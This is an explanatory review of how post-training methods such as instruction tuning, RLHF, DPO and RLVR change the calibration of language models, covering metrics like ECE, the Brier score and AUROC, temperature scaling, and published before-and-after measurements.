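# How instruction tuning, RLHF and direct preference optimization change the calibration of language models: the measurements

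## What calibration means and how post-training changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text that it might produce next. When that text answers a question, researchers can treat the probability as the model's confidence in the answer. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with a probability of 80% are right. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to meteorologists of the 1960s and 1970s, who used it to judge weather forecasters.

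Developers build a chat assistant in two phases. Pretraining produces a base model by training a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Post-training is everything that follows, and it turns the base model into an aligned model, which answers questions instead of merely continuing the text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

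Post-training also changes the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, and researchers disagree about how much. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) summarizes the common view that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, while instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) hurt calibration even where accuracy improves. Zhu and colleagues also found that instruction tuning hurts calibration, but when they applied RLHF to a model that had already been instruction-tuned, its calibration hardly changed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked developers' public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found scores on dozens of benchmarks but no measurement of calibration.

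### Confidence and calibration error

Confidence, in this literature, means the probability that a model gives to the answer it has chosen. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out the definitions that later work on language models took over. With $Y$ for the right answer, $\hat{Y}$ for the model's choice and $\hat{P}$ for its confidence, a model is perfectly calibrated if

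$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Calibration is a property of large groups of answers, not of any single answer. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to identify the 30% that are wrong.

Researchers can't check the condition at every value of $p$ with a finite set of questions, so they sort the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and compare each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against mean confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram usually doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on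 only a few questions.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For $n$ answers in $M$ bins, where bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ answers,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between accuracy and confidence in each confidence bin, averaged across bins and weighted by bin size. An ECE of 0 is perfect, and an ECE of 0.10 means that confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average. The value depends somewhat on the number of bins. Guo and colleagues used 15, and Zhu and colleagues used 10.

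An invented case shows the calculation. A base model answers 200 questions. It gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.9, of which 70 are right, and 100 at a confidence of 0.6, of which 55 are right. Its accuracy is 62.5%, and its ECE is

$$0.5 \times |0.70 - 0.90| + 0.5 \times |0.55 - 0.60| = 0.125.$$

After tuning, the model gives all 200 answers with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 130 right, so its accuracy has risen to 65%. All the answers now fall in one bin, so the ECE is the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin, which is 0.30. The tuned model does better on the usual benchmark score, but its probabilities are much less trustworthy.

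Overconfidence means that mean confidence lies above accuracy. In the example it grows from 0.125 to 0.30, the same figures as the ECE, because every bin errs in the same direction. In general the two differ. Gaps of opposite sign cancel when one averages them and do not cancel in ECE, which takes the absolute value first:

$$\text{ECE} \;\ge\; \bigl|\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}\bigr|.$$

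The absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy is a lower bound on ECE, but ECE can be higher. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 0.9 confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half with 0.5 confidence and gets 60% right. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the lower bound is zero, but its ECE is 0.10. The bound is useful when a paper reports accuracy and mean confidence but not ECE.

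### Brier score, discrimination and rescaling

ECE has an awkward property. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, one can push it towards zero by giving every answer the same confidence, namely the model's overall accuracy. The Brier score does not reward that trick in the same way. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, with correctness coded as 1 or 0:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2.$$

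A lower Brier score is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is lowest when each stated probability equals the true chance of being right. It reflects calibration, accuracy and the ability to tell good answers from bad, so two models with equal ECE can have quite different Brier scores.

That last ability is discrimination, and its usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance. Some studies also count high-confidence errors, which are wrong answers with a probability at or above a stated threshold, such as 0.95. At that threshold, the invented base model makes none and the tuned model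 makes 70.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so any function that changes their values but keeps their order leaves AUROC unchanged. Such a function may still reduce ECE to zero. The table shows the results of replacing 0.9 with 0.70 and 0.6 with 0.55 for the base model, and 0.95 with 0.65 for the tuned model.

| | Base | Base, rescaled | Tuned | Tuned, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
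| Accuracy | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| Mean confidence | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.950 | 0.650 |
| ECE | 0.125 | 0 | 0.300 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.229 | 0.318 | 0.228 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Rescaling corrects the tuned model's ECE, but it cannot restore the distinction between surer and less sure answers, because all 200 now have the same confidence. An increase in ECE after post-training therefore doesn't show by itself whether the confidences moved up together, which is easy to undo, or lost information about which answers are right.

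In practice the common repair is temperature scaling. A network computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each option $k$ before it produces probabilities, and temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and lowers the confidence, and one below 1 sharpens it. The option with the largest logit keeps the highest probability, so accuracy does not change. Guo and colleagues fitted $T$ on held-out data and found that adjusting this single number removed most of the miscalibration. For a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes, ECE fell from 0.165 to 0.013.

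Temperature scaling is a monotone function of confidence only when there are two options. With more, the result also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. At $T = 2$, a confidence of 0.50 stays at 0.50 if one other option holds the rest, but drops to 0.37 if three other options share it equally. Temperature scaling can therefore slightly change how questions rank by confidence, which can slightly change AUROC.

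### Four ways to read confidence from a language model

An image classifier has one obvious measure of confidence, but a language model produces text, so researchers have to decide which probability, if any, to use as its confidence in an answer.

For multiple-choice questions, researchers usually measure a model's confidence from the option letters. They label the options A to D, end the prompt where the answer should come, and record the probability of each letter as the next token. Zhu and colleagues did this with MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and placed five solved questions before each new one to make the model respond with a letter. Much of the early evidence comes from this format because the entire answer is a single token.

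A model's confidence is harder to measure when the answer is written out. One can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, but the product shrinks with length, so ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35. Some researchers correct for this by taking the $T$-th root of the product for an answer of $T$ tokens, which gives 0.9 in this example. The same answer can also be worded in many ways, so the probability of any one string understates the probability of the answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the capital of France, where a model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence.

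Their own method measures agreement among samples. They draw 50 responses to the same question at temperature 1, group those that give the same answer, and take the share of the largest group as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses amount to "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. For long responses, a second language model does the grouping. They call a model semantically calibrated when this confidence matches its accuracy. To measure accuracy, they grade the most frequent answer, which can be correct more often than a single response from the same model.

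Finally, one can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, as in "I am 80% sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that users see only the generated text, not the token probabilities, which makes the stated number important in deployment. The stated number is also sensitive to the phrasing of the prompt. A model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse, so a result for one kind of confidence can't be assumed to hold for another.

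### What each stage of training rewards

Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In expectation, this loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Nakkiran and colleagues add that a model can be calibrated without reaching that minimum. They argue that if a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, lowering that confidence would reduce the loss, and long training should already have made such an easy correction.

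This argument is part proof and part conjecture, and it applies to questions that resemble the training text. It extends to later training that uses the same loss. For models trained with RLHF, direct preference optimization (DPO) or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the argument gives no reason to expect calibration but does not rule it out.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The developer collects example responses and trains the model to reproduce them token by token with the cross-entropy loss. This is called instruction tuning when the examples are responses to instructions. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 training prompts, with demonstrations from hired labelers. Although cross-entropy is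 a proper loss, training a model too long on a small data set can still make its probabilities less accurate. InstructGPT's validation loss began to get worse after one pass through the data, but Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes because human ratings and reward scores kept improving. Guo and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in an image classifier, whose test error fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss on the test data got worse.

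RLHF replaces the example response with a judgement about which response is better. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine responses to a prompt and asked for a ranking. They then trained a reward model, a network that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$, so that the difference between two scores predicts the odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other. In the last step the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model $\pi$ to maximize

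$$E[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term keeps the model near a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the output distribution has moved from the reference. If every response the new model produces is 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference model, the divergence is about 1 nat. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference.

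RLHF scores whole responses, and Lambert describes what models learn from it as largely style and subtle preference. The reward doesn't measure whether the model's probabilities match observed frequencies. Without the KL penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response to each prompt.

DPO pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) apply a classification loss to the language model itself, using pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The change is larger when the model, relative to the reference model, still ranks the pair wrongly. The loss falls as the margin between the two responses widens, and $\beta$ again controls how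 far the model moves from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* also explains why a developer would want a model to depart from the frequencies in its training text. If half of all people believe a misconception, the model should capture that fact but should not assert the misconception in half of its answers on the subject.

RLVR keeps the machinery of RLHF and drops the human judgement. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, describes a program that checks a response to, say, a mathematical problem and returns a fixed reward if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. One might expect a reward for correctness to favour calibration, but it does not. Take questions on which option A is right 70% of the time and option B 30%, with nothing to tell the cases apart. A model that answers A with probability $a$ earns on average

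$$0.7a + 0.3(1-a) = 0.3 + 0.4a,$$

which is largest at $a = 1$. The cross-entropy loss on the same questions is lowest at $a = 0.7$. Full confidence in an answer that is right 70% of the time maximizes the reward, and only a KL penalty, if there is one, keeps the model short of it. *SanSi* (2026) states the general point: such a reward trains the answer and not the probability.

The poor calibration comes from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) considers a model that states its confidence along with its answer. A reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so it gives the model no incentive to state it accurately. If the reward also subtracts the Brier score, the expected total is highest when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right, and a large enough weight on correctness preserves the incentive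 to find the best answer. *SanSi* reports a trial of a related reward, which subtracts the probability that the model gave to its answer. In three runs with different random seeds, ECE was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, against 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for supervised training, with accuracy within a percentage point. The trial is weak evidence about chat assistants because that system chooses among given options, but it does show that a model trained with reinforcement learning can be well calibrated.

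## What Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2022 and 2023

Anthropic in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023 published calibration curves for their own models after RLHF. Both found that the probabilities their models gave to multiple-choice answers became less well calibrated. Anthropic also tested a change of temperature and found that it largely corrected the problem. OpenAI reported no such test.

### Anthropic's temperature adjustment

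Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, worked mainly with Anthropic's base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. They measured confidence as the probability a model gave to each option letter. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on MMLU and on the multiple-choice tasks of BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tests. These models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, which uses questions that invite plausible but false answers.

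The good calibration depended on the question format. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out its chosen option instead of giving the letter, and when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely. Their base-model results are therefore a reference point measured under favourable conditions.

Kadavath and colleagues report their RLHF result in one paragraph and call it a quick experiment. They examined models that had been trained from the same base models with reinforcement learning to be helpful and harmless. Without any adjustment, these models looked very miscalibrated. This did not surprise them, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. They then set the temperature to 2.5 for every evaluation, and most of the miscalibration disappeared.

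Kadavath and colleagues show calibration curves for the RLHF policies on three evaluations. They sort the probabilities into ten bins of equal size and plot the share of correct options in each bin against the bin's mean probability. Every option counts, including the ones the model rejected, so a question with four options supplies four probabilities. An overconfident model's curve therefore falls below the diagonal on the right, where the options the model favoured are correct less often than their probabilities imply, and rises above the diagonal on the left, where options the model had almost ruled out are correct too often. The text gives no ECE for the policies at either temperature, so readers can only estimate the improvement from the chart.

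A temperature of 2.5 is a large correction. On a question with four options, where the three rejected options share the remaining probability equally, it lowers a confidence of 0.90 to 0.55, 0.99 to 0.76, and 0.999 to 0.89. If the corrected values are about right, the unadjusted policy was assigning 0.90 to answers that were right only a little more than half the time.

One temperature worked for all three evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had multiplied the logits by roughly the same factor throughout. If RLHF had sharpened the probabilities much more on some kinds of question than on others, no single temperature could have corrected them all. Such uniform scaling can happen when answers to which the base model already gave high probability receive higher rewards. In an earlier Anthropic test of gender bias, RLHF policies also scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

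Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix. For example, a temperature could not restore a lost difference between surer and less sure answers. The experiment included no AUROC or Brier score for the policies, so we can't tell whether they had already lost some of that difference. Kadavath and colleagues said only that the result gave them hope that good calibration can survive some forms of fine-tuning.

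Other researchers have since used Anthropic's temperature of 2.5. *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection* (2024) applied it to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, and measured confidence as the probability of the word "True" relative to "False" when the model judged its own output. The average calibration error was 0.48 on a set of biographies and 0.46 on a set of history questions. When the same model wrote its confidence as a number, the errors were 0.30 and 0.29. There is no measurement at a temperature of 1 for comparison, so 2.5 may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not produce good calibration. The value worked for Anthropic's policies on Anthropic's evaluations, and there is little reason to expect it to work for another model on another task.

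### The GPT-4 plots

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's calibration on the same subset of MMLU before and after post-training. As in Anthropic's chart, the bins hold the probabilities of all four options, A to D, and the vertical axis gives the accuracy within each bin. OpenAI describes the pretrained model as highly calibrated and writes in the caption that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The text and caption give no ECE. The values people usually quote from the plots are 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the post-trained one, often called the PPO model, which would be about a tenfold increase.

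Neither value is directly comparable with an ECE for chosen answers only. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to its chosen option and 0.01 to each of the other three, and is right 85% of the time. Counting chosen answers only, its ECE is 0.12. If all four options count, the chosen ones still have a gap of 0.12 but make up only a quarter of the data. The other options are each right 5% of the time, which is a gap of 0.04, so the ECE is

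$$0.25 \times 0.12 + 0.75 \times 0.04 = 0.06.$$

The same model gets half the error under the second method. Kadavath and colleagues drew their curves from all the options but calculated ECE from the top choices alone, noting that this gives a larger value. OpenAI does not say which method it used. If its ECE covers all four options, as its plots do, 0.074 could correspond to a gap of around 0.15 for the chosen answers.

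A model can also become overconfident by getting worse at the questions while its confidence stays the same. OpenAI reports that the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice questions of the exams it tried, so this probably doesn't explain most of the loss of calibration. But *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) reports that the base model was 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the released model on medical tests. With no solved examples in the prompt, the base model did better in all six MMLU subjects tested. Some of the loss in OpenAI's plots could therefore come from lower accuracy rather than sharper probabilities, depending on which MMLU questions OpenAI used.

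Nori and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft and OpenAI, also drew a calibration curve for the released GPT-4 on practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination, using only the probability of the selected answer. In the bin where GPT-4's confidence averaged 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right only 55% of the time at a similar confidence. GPT-4's three-point gap is small, given OpenAI's report that post-training significantly hurt its calibration, but it comes from a single bin and a different set of questions. Although Nori and colleagues had both the base model and the released one, they compared them only on accuracy and drew no calibration curve for the base model, so they did not check OpenAI's comparison on new questions.

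The plots also can't show which part of post-training caused the loss, because the second plot reflects the combined effect of every part. OpenAI names RLHF as the method but withholds the details of the training and the data. It does say that, besides using human preference judgements, it added example responses for supervised fine-tuning in areas where it wanted to steer the model, and used GPT-4 itself as a classifier to reward appropriate refusals of harmful requests.

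### What remained untested

Anthropic and OpenAI both reported worse calibration. It is less clear whether they saw the same kind of change, because OpenAI published no curve for GPT-4 at an adjusted temperature. If GPT-4's probabilities had simply become too sharp, adjusting the temperature might have restored most of the calibration, as it did for Anthropic. The published plots are consistent with that explanation, but also with a loss of calibration that no temperature could correct.

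*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), an outside study, compares several ways of extracting confidence from the released versions of GPT-4, ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 2. For GPT-4, the probabilities stated in its responses were substantially better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, even after temperature scaling. The study included no base model, so it can't show whether scaling would have recovered the calibration that GPT-4 had before post-training.

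The curves from both companies measure only the probability that the model will choose a given answer letter. After reinforcement learning, a model may choose the more likely option nearly every time, which appears as overconfidence on a calibration plot. The same model may still give a reasonable estimate when asked how likely its answer is to be right.

Each company reported results for models from a single training recipe, tested on multiple-choice questions. Neither published calibration curves for checkpoints partway through post-training, which would have shown whether calibration worsened early or late and whether it worsened steadily. Anthropic had described its RLHF procedure in an earlier paper, but neither company released its base model's weights, so independent researchers could not repeat the comparison or extend it to written answers.

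### Later disclosures by laboratories

No other before-and-after calibration plot from a frontier laboratory is known from 2024 to 2026. The main evidence for this is Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's September 2026 review of nine recent models. They name the GPT-4 report as an earlier exception and say that later releases did not continue the practice. They call their review illustrative rather than complete, and accept that they may have missed isolated cases.

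Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a related measurement. On factual questions that the model must answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. These counts describe how readily a model answers when it might be wrong. Measuring calibration would also require the model's confidence in each answer, and measuring the effect of post-training would require the same data from the base model.

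Researchers still rely on the plots from 2023 because there are no newer ones to cite. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprinted them as evidence that base models are often calibrated and that post-trained models may not be. The paper included no plot of a later model, although three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

The theory that the plots illustrate in that paper concerns a different quantity. Kalai and colleagues take the set $A$ of all texts to which a base model $\hat{p}$ gives more than a certain probability. They compare the model's total probability for this set with the set's share of the training distribution $p$:

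$$\delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|.$$

Kalai and colleagues expect $\delta$ to be small for a base model, for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues gave. If $\delta$ were large, a simple rescaling of the probabilities in $A$ would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues then prove that a model with a small $\delta$ must make certain kinds of error, so a model that avoids those errors cannot be calibrated in this sense.

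The GPT-4 plots measure whether the probability of an option letter matches how often that letter is right. Good calibration on option letters does not establish that $\delta$ is small. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small $\delta$ is a weaker requirement than a low ECE, because $\delta$ involves only one threshold. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper on the same theory, also reprinted the plots and noted that they show calibration on a multiple-choice test, not calibration of generated text.

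Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the GPT-4 report for the broader claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. The report supports only part of this claim. It shows worse calibration after post-training but doesn't separate the effects of instruction tuning and RLHF. Accuracy improved after RLHF on TruthfulQA, but the calibration plots are for MMLU, and the base and post-trained models scored about the same on the exam questions. The claim may well be correct, but measuring the effect of each stage requires models whose intermediate checkpoints researchers can study.

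## Base and chat models compared on multiple-choice questions

Developers who release a model's weights often publish both a base model and a chat model made from it. Outside researchers can ask both the same questions, repeating the comparison that Anthropic and OpenAI made on their own models. Most of these studies find that the chat version is more overconfident, but the gap varies widely between models, and on some tasks the chat version is better calibrated.

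### Llama 2 before and after RLHF

*Just Ask for Calibration*, by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, includes an early comparison of the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama-2-70B. The questions come from TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (school science) and TruthfulQA, and they call for short written answers, not option letters. For each question, Tian and colleagues sampled ten answers from the chat model, took the most common one as its choice and used that answer's share of the ten as the confidence.

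The paper reports that RLHF generally made calibration worse, but it shows the base model's results only in a bar chart. The chat model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.151 on TriviaQA, 0.266 on SciQ and 0.405 on TruthfulQA. When the chat model stated a probability instead, its ECE was 0.071, 0.196 and 0.386, respectively.

The chart also shows AUC, which is not the same as AUROC. This AUC is the average of the accuracies on the most confident 10% of answers, the most confident 20%, and so on. The chat model's values were 0.865, 0.707 and 0.407. Because the measure depends on accuracy as well as ranking, it can fall after RLHF just because the model gets more questions wrong, even if the model is no worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

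Temperature scaling lowered the chat model's ECE only a little, to 0.124, 0.189 and 0.361, a much smaller improvement than Anthropic had seen in its own policies. This may be partly due to the sampling method, because when all ten samples agree, the confidence is exactly 1 and no temperature can lower it.

Estimating a model's confidence from ten samples also tends to overstate it. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more common one will make up 62% of ten samples on average. This bias is largest for models that spread their probability widely, as base models tend to, so it probably doesn't explain why the chat version looked worse.

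### Uncertainty about the answer and about the format

A model can give an option letter a low probability for two quite different reasons. It may be unsure which option is right, or it may not expect the next token to be a letter at all. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, separate the two by writing the probability of a response $y$ to a question $x$ as a product:

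$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x).$$

Here $F$ is the format in which the response opens directly with a choice. The term $p(F \mid x)$ is the probability that the model uses this format, and He and colleagues call uncertainty about whether it does format uncertainty. The term $p(y \mid x, F)$ is the probability that the model gives choice $y$ when it uses the format, and answer uncertainty is uncertainty about which choice it gives.

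Suppose a base model sees a question without any solved examples and gives A a probability of 0.12, B 0.04, C 0.02 and D 0.02. These probabilities add up to only 0.20 because most of the probability goes to other continuations, such as an explanation. Given that the model answers with a letter, the probability of A is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60. The table shows how two changes affect this invented model, assuming that answers of this kind are right 60% of the time.

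| | Total for the four letters | Probability of A, given a letter | Measured confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no examples | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Base, with examples | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After tuning | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the first row, the model looks badly underconfident, although its relative probabilities for the options are perfectly calibrated. Solved examples fix this by showing the model which format to use. Tuning also teaches the format, but in this example it shifts more probability to the top option, which makes the model overconfident by 0.30.

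He and colleagues looked for this pattern in Llama and Llama 2 base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared these with Vicuna, an open chatbot built on Llama, and with Llama-2-Chat. The seven tasks included MMLU, logic puzzles, common-sense questions and classifying film reviews. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter among all possible next tokens, and calculated ECE from the chosen answers only.

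They also asked for answers in two styles, "A" and "(A)". In the second style, the probability of the opening bracket gives a convenient estimate of format uncertainty, because the answer must begin with it. Once the prompt supplies the bracket, the probability of the letter mostly reflects the choice of answer.

The base models behaved much like the invented one. Without examples or the bracket, they were underconfident on MMLU and gave the answer letters little total probability. Five solved examples raised that total and brought confidence close to accuracy, especially in the largest models. The examples made much less difference when the bracket was present.

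The chat models were overconfident with and without examples. Averaged over tasks and answer styles, each had a higher ECE than its base model. Examples could change the format the chat models preferred but hardly affected their calibration. Among the larger models, the chat versions' advantage in accuracy shrank or disappeared, but the gap in calibration remained.

On individual tasks, however, a chat model sometimes had a lower ECE than its base model when the base model was underconfident without examples in the prompt. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, the chat models lost this advantage once the prompt contained examples. A comparison without examples can therefore make tuning appear to improve calibration merely because the prompt does not show the base model how to respond.

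The split depends on the assumption that a base model's choice is well calibrated once the format is settled. He et al. found that Llama-2-70B fits this assumption most consistently across their tasks. The assumption is less reliable for smaller models, so tuning does not account for all of the error that remains after format uncertainty is removed.

The study followed two released models through post-training to see when the two uncertainties change. Alpaca-Farm applies SFT and then PPO to Llama 7B, and the model's confidence on MMLU rose at both stages. Zephyr applies SFT and then DPO to Mistral 7B, whose confidence did not change during SFT but rose sharply during DPO. The SFT version of Mistral was the only tuned model in the study that kept its base model's calibration on these questions.

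He and colleagues then trained Llama 7B themselves on a deliberately simple task. Each question named an English word, and the model had to pick the option containing it. The base model managed this 70% of the time. They updated only a small set of added parameters, and they varied which part of the response the training rewarded:

- In the format versions, SFT applied its loss only to the opening bracket, and DPO compared responses that made the same choice in different formats.
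- In the choice versions, SFT applied its loss only to the letter, and DPO compared different choices in the same format.
- The mixed versions trained both at once.

After format training, accuracy, confidence and ECE on MMLU stayed close to those of the base model given solved examples. Choice training and mixed training both made the model overconfident on MMLU subjects such as law and chemistry, even though the choice task only required picking out a word. DPO on choices produced the most overconfidence.

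This is good evidence that sharpening the choice causes the overconfidence, because the base model was the same every time, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary chat training. The word task has an obvious right answer, so near-total confidence is appropriate there, and the harm comes when that confidence carries over to harder questions. Real training data contain few lettered choices, and He and colleagues say they don't know how to separate format from choice in open-ended responses.

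They also tested how closely a change of temperature could bring Llama-2-Chat 70B's option probabilities to the base model's, fitting a separate temperature for each task with five examples. The fitted values ranged from 1.25 on OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, to 3.62 on a test of toxic-comment detection. The value for MMLU was 2.27, close to Anthropic's 2.5. Tuning had evidently sharpened the model's probabilities by very different amounts on different tasks, so the single temperature that worked on Anthropic's three evaluations does not work on every task.

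Even within MMLU, the effect of temperature correction varied by subject. Averaged over the 57 subjects with equal weight, the chat model's ECE was 0.17 without correction, 0.11 at a temperature of 2.5 and 0.10 with temperatures fitted from the base model. A temperature of 2.5 reduced the error from 0.37 to 0.19 on moral scenarios but raised it from 0.07 to 0.24 on jurisprudence, where the model was already well calibrated.

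Some of the remaining error is probably noise. If a subject's 100 questions are split into ten bins of 10, and the true accuracy in a bin is 0.70, the measured accuracy will differ from it by about 0.11 on average through chance alone. Adjusting the temperature may therefore have removed more of the real miscalibration than the averages suggest.

### Tuned weights and the chat template

Chat models normally receive questions inside a chat template, a fixed layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant, while base models receive plain text. A comparison that follows both conventions changes both the weights and the layout, so it can't show which change caused a loss of calibration.

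*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) added a third condition in which the tuned model receives the base model's plain prompt. Comparing the two models on that prompt isolates the effect of the weights, while comparing the tuned model with and without the chat template isolates the effect of the prompt's layout.

The study tested six pairs of models on MMLU and read confidence from the option letters. The table gives the ECE in each condition, and the last column gives the tuned model's error rate with the template.

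| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template | Error rate with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 0.271 |

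On average, tuning the weights raised ECE by 0.131, and the template added another 0.027. The Brier score also got worse at both steps, from 0.153 to 0.217 and then 0.232, although accuracy improved. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that post-training is the main cause of the worse calibration and that the template is a smaller one.

That conclusion holds for the average but not for every family. In the two Llama models, the template accounts for about half of the increase. Qwen3 4B's calibration worsened a great deal because of the change in its weights and hardly at all because of the template. The Gemma and Qwen models dominate the average because their weights changed much more.

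For both tuned Gemma models with the template, ECE almost equals the error rate. This happens when a model gives nearly every answer with a confidence close to 1, because its average confidence then exceeds its accuracy by roughly the share of wrong answers. Such confidences help very little in deciding which answers to trust.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored the probabilities of all four options, as OpenAI did in its plots for GPT-4, but their reported scores appear to cover only the chosen answers. Gemma 3 4B with the template has a Brier score of 0.416 at an accuracy of 58%. At that accuracy, a Brier score averaged over four options can't exceed about 0.35, whereas one for chosen answers only can easily reach 0.42. If so, the scores are comparable with those of He and colleagues but not with OpenAI's plots.

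The comparison also separates the effects of weights and layout slightly imperfectly, because the templated prompt begins with different words from the plain one. The measured effect of the template therefore includes any effect of the wording. An earlier study by He and colleagues compared plain and conversational prompts on chat models and found similar ECE on MMLU when the prompt contained five solved examples. Without examples, the conversational layout had more effect, and whether it raised or lowered ECE depended on the answer style ("A" or "(A)"). The prompts that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues show contain no solved examples, which may be one reason they found a template effect.

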